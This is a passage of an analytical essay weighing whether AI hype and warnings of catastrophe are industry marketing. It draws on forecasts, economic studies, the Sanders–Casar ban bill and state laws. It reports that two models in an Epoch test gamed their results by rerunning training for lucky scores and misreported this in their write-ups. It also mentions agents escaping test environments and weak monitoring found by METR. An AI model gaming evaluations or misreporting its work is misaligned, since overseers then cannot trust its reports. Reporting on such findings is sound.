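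*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, and later raised that to about 75 percent. Some sceptics have done worse. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu recalls that Zitron called Meta a dying company in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22 percent the next year.

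Todd is not a neutral judge, since he helped found 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on risks from AI, and some of the forecasts he scored were his own. Most of the misses he lists concern test scores and revenue. Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but he notes that most correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

His results also change how an older survey should be read. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the opinions of 475 respondents, most of them academics. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 79 percent said that public perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality, and 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of hype still cite these figures. They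 are good evidence of what researchers believed at the time, when the best agents would have failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. But AI researchers' forecasts from the same winter turned out to be far too cautious about mathematics, so the survey is a poor guide to what models can do now, though the respondents may still be right about AGI.

### Whether AI can do AI research

Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI can now automate a major part of AI research and development, which speeds up the people doing it. If AI could do all of this work, each model might help build a better one, and progress could accelerate sharply.

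Epoch AI tested whether AI can do one part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better method of training a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper describing that method. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

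Both models reported otherwise. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both reports also made borrowed ideas look new. A manager who relied on these reports would have been misled about the AI's abilities, even with no salesman involved.

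This was one task, and newer models have come out since. Two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not fully match the human paper even though they had probably seen it in training. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two further case studies, in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions but the original researchers rejected the results. Clark's claim that AI does much of the coding is consistent with Epoch's finding that it can't yet run a project from idea to result. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast". In a November review for the evaluation group METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) agreed about the pace and added that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, which is a reason not to rely on October's result for long.

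### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can progress rapidly without causing sudden upheaval. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. They separate invention (better models), application (products built on the models) and diffusion (the technology's spread into ordinary use). Invention can be very fast. Application takes longer, because developers have to make products reliable enough for a particular job. Diffusion is slowest, because people must learn new skills and organisations must change their routines, and in areas such as medicine, safety rules rightly slow it further. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors at first, and saw large gains only some forty years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

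If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments will have time to notice and correct problems. The two therefore favour resilience, which means helping society withstand and recover from harm through measures such as stronger cyber defences, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose drastic controls such as restricting powerful models to a few approved companies. They argue that such controls would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few firms not making mistakes.

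A good reply is that some dangers can arise before AI spreads widely. An attacker needs only one capable model and a target, even if hospitals may need twenty years to reorganise around AI. In July 2026 one researcher working with a Claude model broke a candidate standard for digital signatures in 60 hours. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would also barely apply if AI came to automate AI research, because it would only have to spread through a few firms whose staff already use AI all day. They answer that research has its own bottlenecks and that even a very capable system gains power only through what people let it do. For now, the Epoch test supports their point about bottlenecks.

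For the wider economy, the evidence mostly supports them. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the Danish study that Hanna cited, linked surveys of workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Its results are slightly more favorable to the technology than her summary. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average. The effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average change larger than 1 percent. However, the surveys ran in 2023 and 2024, so the study covers early chatbots and does not cover agents that can finish a freelance commission.

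One of the best 2026 estimates of AI's effect on firms comes from *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and other economists. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but over 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives guessed that AI would have modest effects over the next three, raising productivity by 1.4 percent and cutting employment by 0.7 percent. The survey came out in February, when the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 5 percent.

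Averages can also hide losses in particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Economists dispute how much of this decline AI caused, since interest rates rose and technology firms cut back on hiring in the same period.

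These findings only partly support the complaint that hype creates urgency. Firms have adopted AI quickly, as critics of hype would expect, but most have changed little as a result, so rushed adoption may typically lead to a wasted subscription rather than a ruined service. The findings also support Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience in ordinary workplaces, where there should be time to respond. They are much weaker evidence against strict controls on frontier developers, because research inside those companies could speed up long before any effect appeared in Danish wage records.

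## Whether warnings of catastrophe are marketing and a distraction

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in response to recent incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped from test environments and reached outside networks. The bill would impose much stricter controls on frontier developers than Narayanan and Kapoor would accept. Writers on the left began to argue over whether Sanders and Casar had fallen for the industry's marketing.

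Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half is loose enough that a prosecutor might apply it to models already on sale. The bill, which has not become law, would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported penalties of up to 20 years in prison and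 considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### Seymour and Phillips

Some warnings came from inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent.

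Richard Seymour, a British socialist author, answered on X that the risk was "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game. In a longer and more careful argument, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026), he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say but argues that their warnings still help the industry, because a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also looks worth an enormous investment. Like Gebru, he thinks the danger also gives developers an excuse to try to build the technology first.

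Seymour also disputes the forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that an AI trained towards the wrong goal would have reasons to hide that goal, gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Seymour replies that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. He thinks researchers who talk about its goals are describing regularities in its output, and that people who predict extinction treat those regularities as causes that can generate further goals. This is a fair warning about vocabulary, but like the octopus argument it doesn't settle what a system can do. If agents regularly get around the limits that people set, their operators have a problem whether or not anything inside the agents counts as a goal.

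In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Leigh Phillips (2026) replies to Seymour and other sceptics on the left. Phillips admits that their suspicion seems reasonable after the hype over crypto and the Metaverse, and lists earlier scares that came to nothing, including fears that the Large Hadron Collider would create black holes. But the boy who cried wolf did eventually face a real wolf, so Phillips wants people to examine the evidence. Phillips also points out that many of those raising the alarm have no AI to sell. One is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to the banking system.

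Both writers discuss "criti-hype", a term whose target has changed since Lee Vinsel coined it. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Vinsel criticized outside critics, mainly academics and journalists, who believed companies' claims about their own power and turned them into nightmare scenarios. He thought this kept them from studying more ordinary problems. Seymour applies the word to people who build the technology. In both uses, the term fits only if the claim is exaggerated, so anyone who dismisses a warning as criti-hype has already assumed that the danger is not real.

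*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, by Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix, makes an academic version of Seymour's argument by comparing fear of AI to a moral panic. In a classic moral panic, newspapers and politicians present a marginal group as a threat to society. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI executives have inverted this by spreading alarm about their own products, which makes those products look powerful while the executives ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules. That describes some of the people who raise the alarm, but not outsiders such as Bailey and Malo Bourgon.

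### Who confirms the danger

If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning gives listeners no reason to change their minds about the danger. A profit motive can make a warning uninformative, but it can't turn the warning into evidence of safety. To learn whether the danger is real, listeners have to check the claim or ask someone else.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) adds that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that called fear of AI doomsday a distraction that benefits tech firms. He compares the editors to the NASA officials who dismissed engineers' warnings about the space shuttle *Challenger* the day before it exploded, killing its crew of seven. One objection is that a large enough imaginary disaster could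 then justify forbidding almost anything. Price answers that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. But Seymour disputes these estimates, and nobody has measured Hubinger's 10 percent. Price's principle is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't settle whether a ban would do more good than harm.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can test them now, which lets them hold investors' attention for longer than ordinary hype. Forecasts of extinction are also too distant and vague to test now, but warnings about a particular dangerous ability can be tested, and cryptography offers a good test.

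In July 2026, one researcher and a Claude model broke HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering. Digital signatures let a computer verify that a message or file is authentic, and HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic described the attack on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped to find the attack for about $100,000. The attack exploits a mathematical symmetry that reviewers had missed for two years, and it effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic also released code that can break the smallest version of HAWK in under four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July.

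Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing what its model could do, but the attack was real, and HAWK's designers had every reason to look for a mistake in the attack. However, nobody had deployed HAWK, and Anthropic itself wrote that the discovery affected no production systems. The case shows that AI can find weaknesses that experts have missed, which is a good reason for a central banker to worry, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

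Anthropic has sometimes been more reassuring than outsiders think it should be. In its risk report, it judged that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR assessed this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

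A company trying to sell its models through fear probably wouldn't publish a report that outsiders find too comforting. METR's review doesn't support Hubinger's figure either, since METR agrees that the risk was low in July. But if the risk is low mainly because the models can't do much harm, the risk should rise as they improve, unless safeguards improve too.

Critics can also reject the industry's claims and still take the danger seriously. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that LLMs are overhyped and unreliable, yet he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he argued that an AI does not have to be superintelligent to do serious damage, since people can misuse an unreliable system or give it too much control. On this view, hype is one cause of the danger because it persuades people to trust unreliable systems.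 In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic similarly blames overstated capabilities for the use of AI in war and health care. Marcus's premise that LLMs are overhyped and unreliable fits freelance work, where the best agent still fails most projects, better than it fits mathematics.

### What the warnings cost

Coxon gave up his job about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. Several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Under the bill, companies that break the ban would face what Sanders's office calls a "corporate death penalty". These acts would be an odd way to promote a product, and they are good evidence of sincerity. But Seymour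 has already granted that these people are sincere, and they could still be wrong.

The companies have risked less. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office quoted past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep them.

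On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors are free to keep training.

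A delay can cost a company a lot and still give the public little extra time. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which probably means losing some sales. But it announced the pause eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors in the offering had already paid. The pause is modest evidence that Anthropic takes its own warnings seriously, though it doesn't show that the company would stop if stopping were very expensive.

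### The distraction experiments

Even a sincere and accurate warning might draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British.

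The two political scientists randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

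As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
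|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if P is below 0.05. The adjustment allows for the number of comparisons, since anyone who makes enough of them will find some differences by chance. Six of the seven effects are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction hypothesis predicts, but only one of those six is significant.

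In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred, an effect that barely missed significance. Hoes and Gilardi did not find this effect again in a third experiment three weeks later, which had a larger sample. The third result (unadjusted P = 0.45) is hard to reconcile with a true drop of more than about 0.2 points out of ten. However, the third experiment did not exactly repeat the second, because its sample was entirely American and participants rated every harm instead of only one.

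These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care less about present harms. They can't show what years of such coverage would do, and they didn't test lawmakers. A member of the public can worry about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a Senate committee has limited hearings and staff, so time it spends on one subject leaves less for others.

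### What legislatures have done

The three best-known examples of states that passed laws on frontier risk did not neglect present harms, which is evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe use up lawmakers' attention. The frontier provisions below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| State | Law on frontier risk | Law on present harms |
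|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 (2025): developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | SB 243 (2025): companion chatbots need safeguards against suicide and extra protections for minors |
| New York | RAISE Act (2025): developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | A 2025 law: companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
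| Illinois | SB 315 (2026): large developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | HB 3773 (2024): employers may not use AI that discriminates against workers |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, on frontier risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks apart. New York and Illinois acted on present harms before they acted on frontier risk. Congress has passed the Take It Down Act against fake nudes but no law on frontier risk, which is the opposite of what would be expected if warnings of catastrophe distracted lawmakers from present harms. Lawmakers might still have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

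Industry opposition and deregulation explain the failure of bills on present harms better than warnings of catastrophe do. The recorded objections to these bills were usually about cost and scope. Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill on automated firing and discipline because he thought its requirements were too broad, and Colorado postponed its law against AI discrimination after businesses objected. Frontier bills have met the same resistance. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which Gizmodo describes as a limit on rules his administration considers overly burdensome, threatens both kinds of law.

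The clearest sign of displacement comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Phillips cites the institute as an independent voice on serious risk, but the change shows that a public body can drop a present harm when it takes up graver ones. The new priorities still included crimes that people already commit with AI, such as fraud and making images of child sexual abuse.

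The three state laws also bear on the complaint about entrenchment. The RAISE Act and the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't shut out small competitors. They don't constrain large ones much either. The maximum penalty for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which may make critics suspicious. But a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, so part of the industry evidently did not see that law as good marketing.

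### Attempts to join the two camps

Sanders had already combined the two sets of concerns in March 2026, before the September dispute. The findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe. The bill would halt construction of data centres until Congress required government review of AI systems before release and protected people from higher electricity prices, climate damage and job losses. Sanders therefore used warnings about the future to help make the case for action on present harms.

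Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) likewise treats job losses and security dangers as problems that governments can manage only by taking on the AI industry's concentrated power. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two more directly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguishes a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system from an accumulation of smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, that could weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. If the accumulation is plausible, work on present harms also addresses existential risk. But it would not protect against a sudden takeover, so it can't replace the controls that Sanders and Casar want.

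Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who disagree with them on most questions in AI forecasting. All five agreed that AI will behave as a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI, if it came soon, would not be normal. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require transparency and learn to track what AI companies are doing. They thought it would be bad for a company to automate its research in secret and set off a rapid, self-reinforcing increase in capability. They want governments to watch for this, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will happen.
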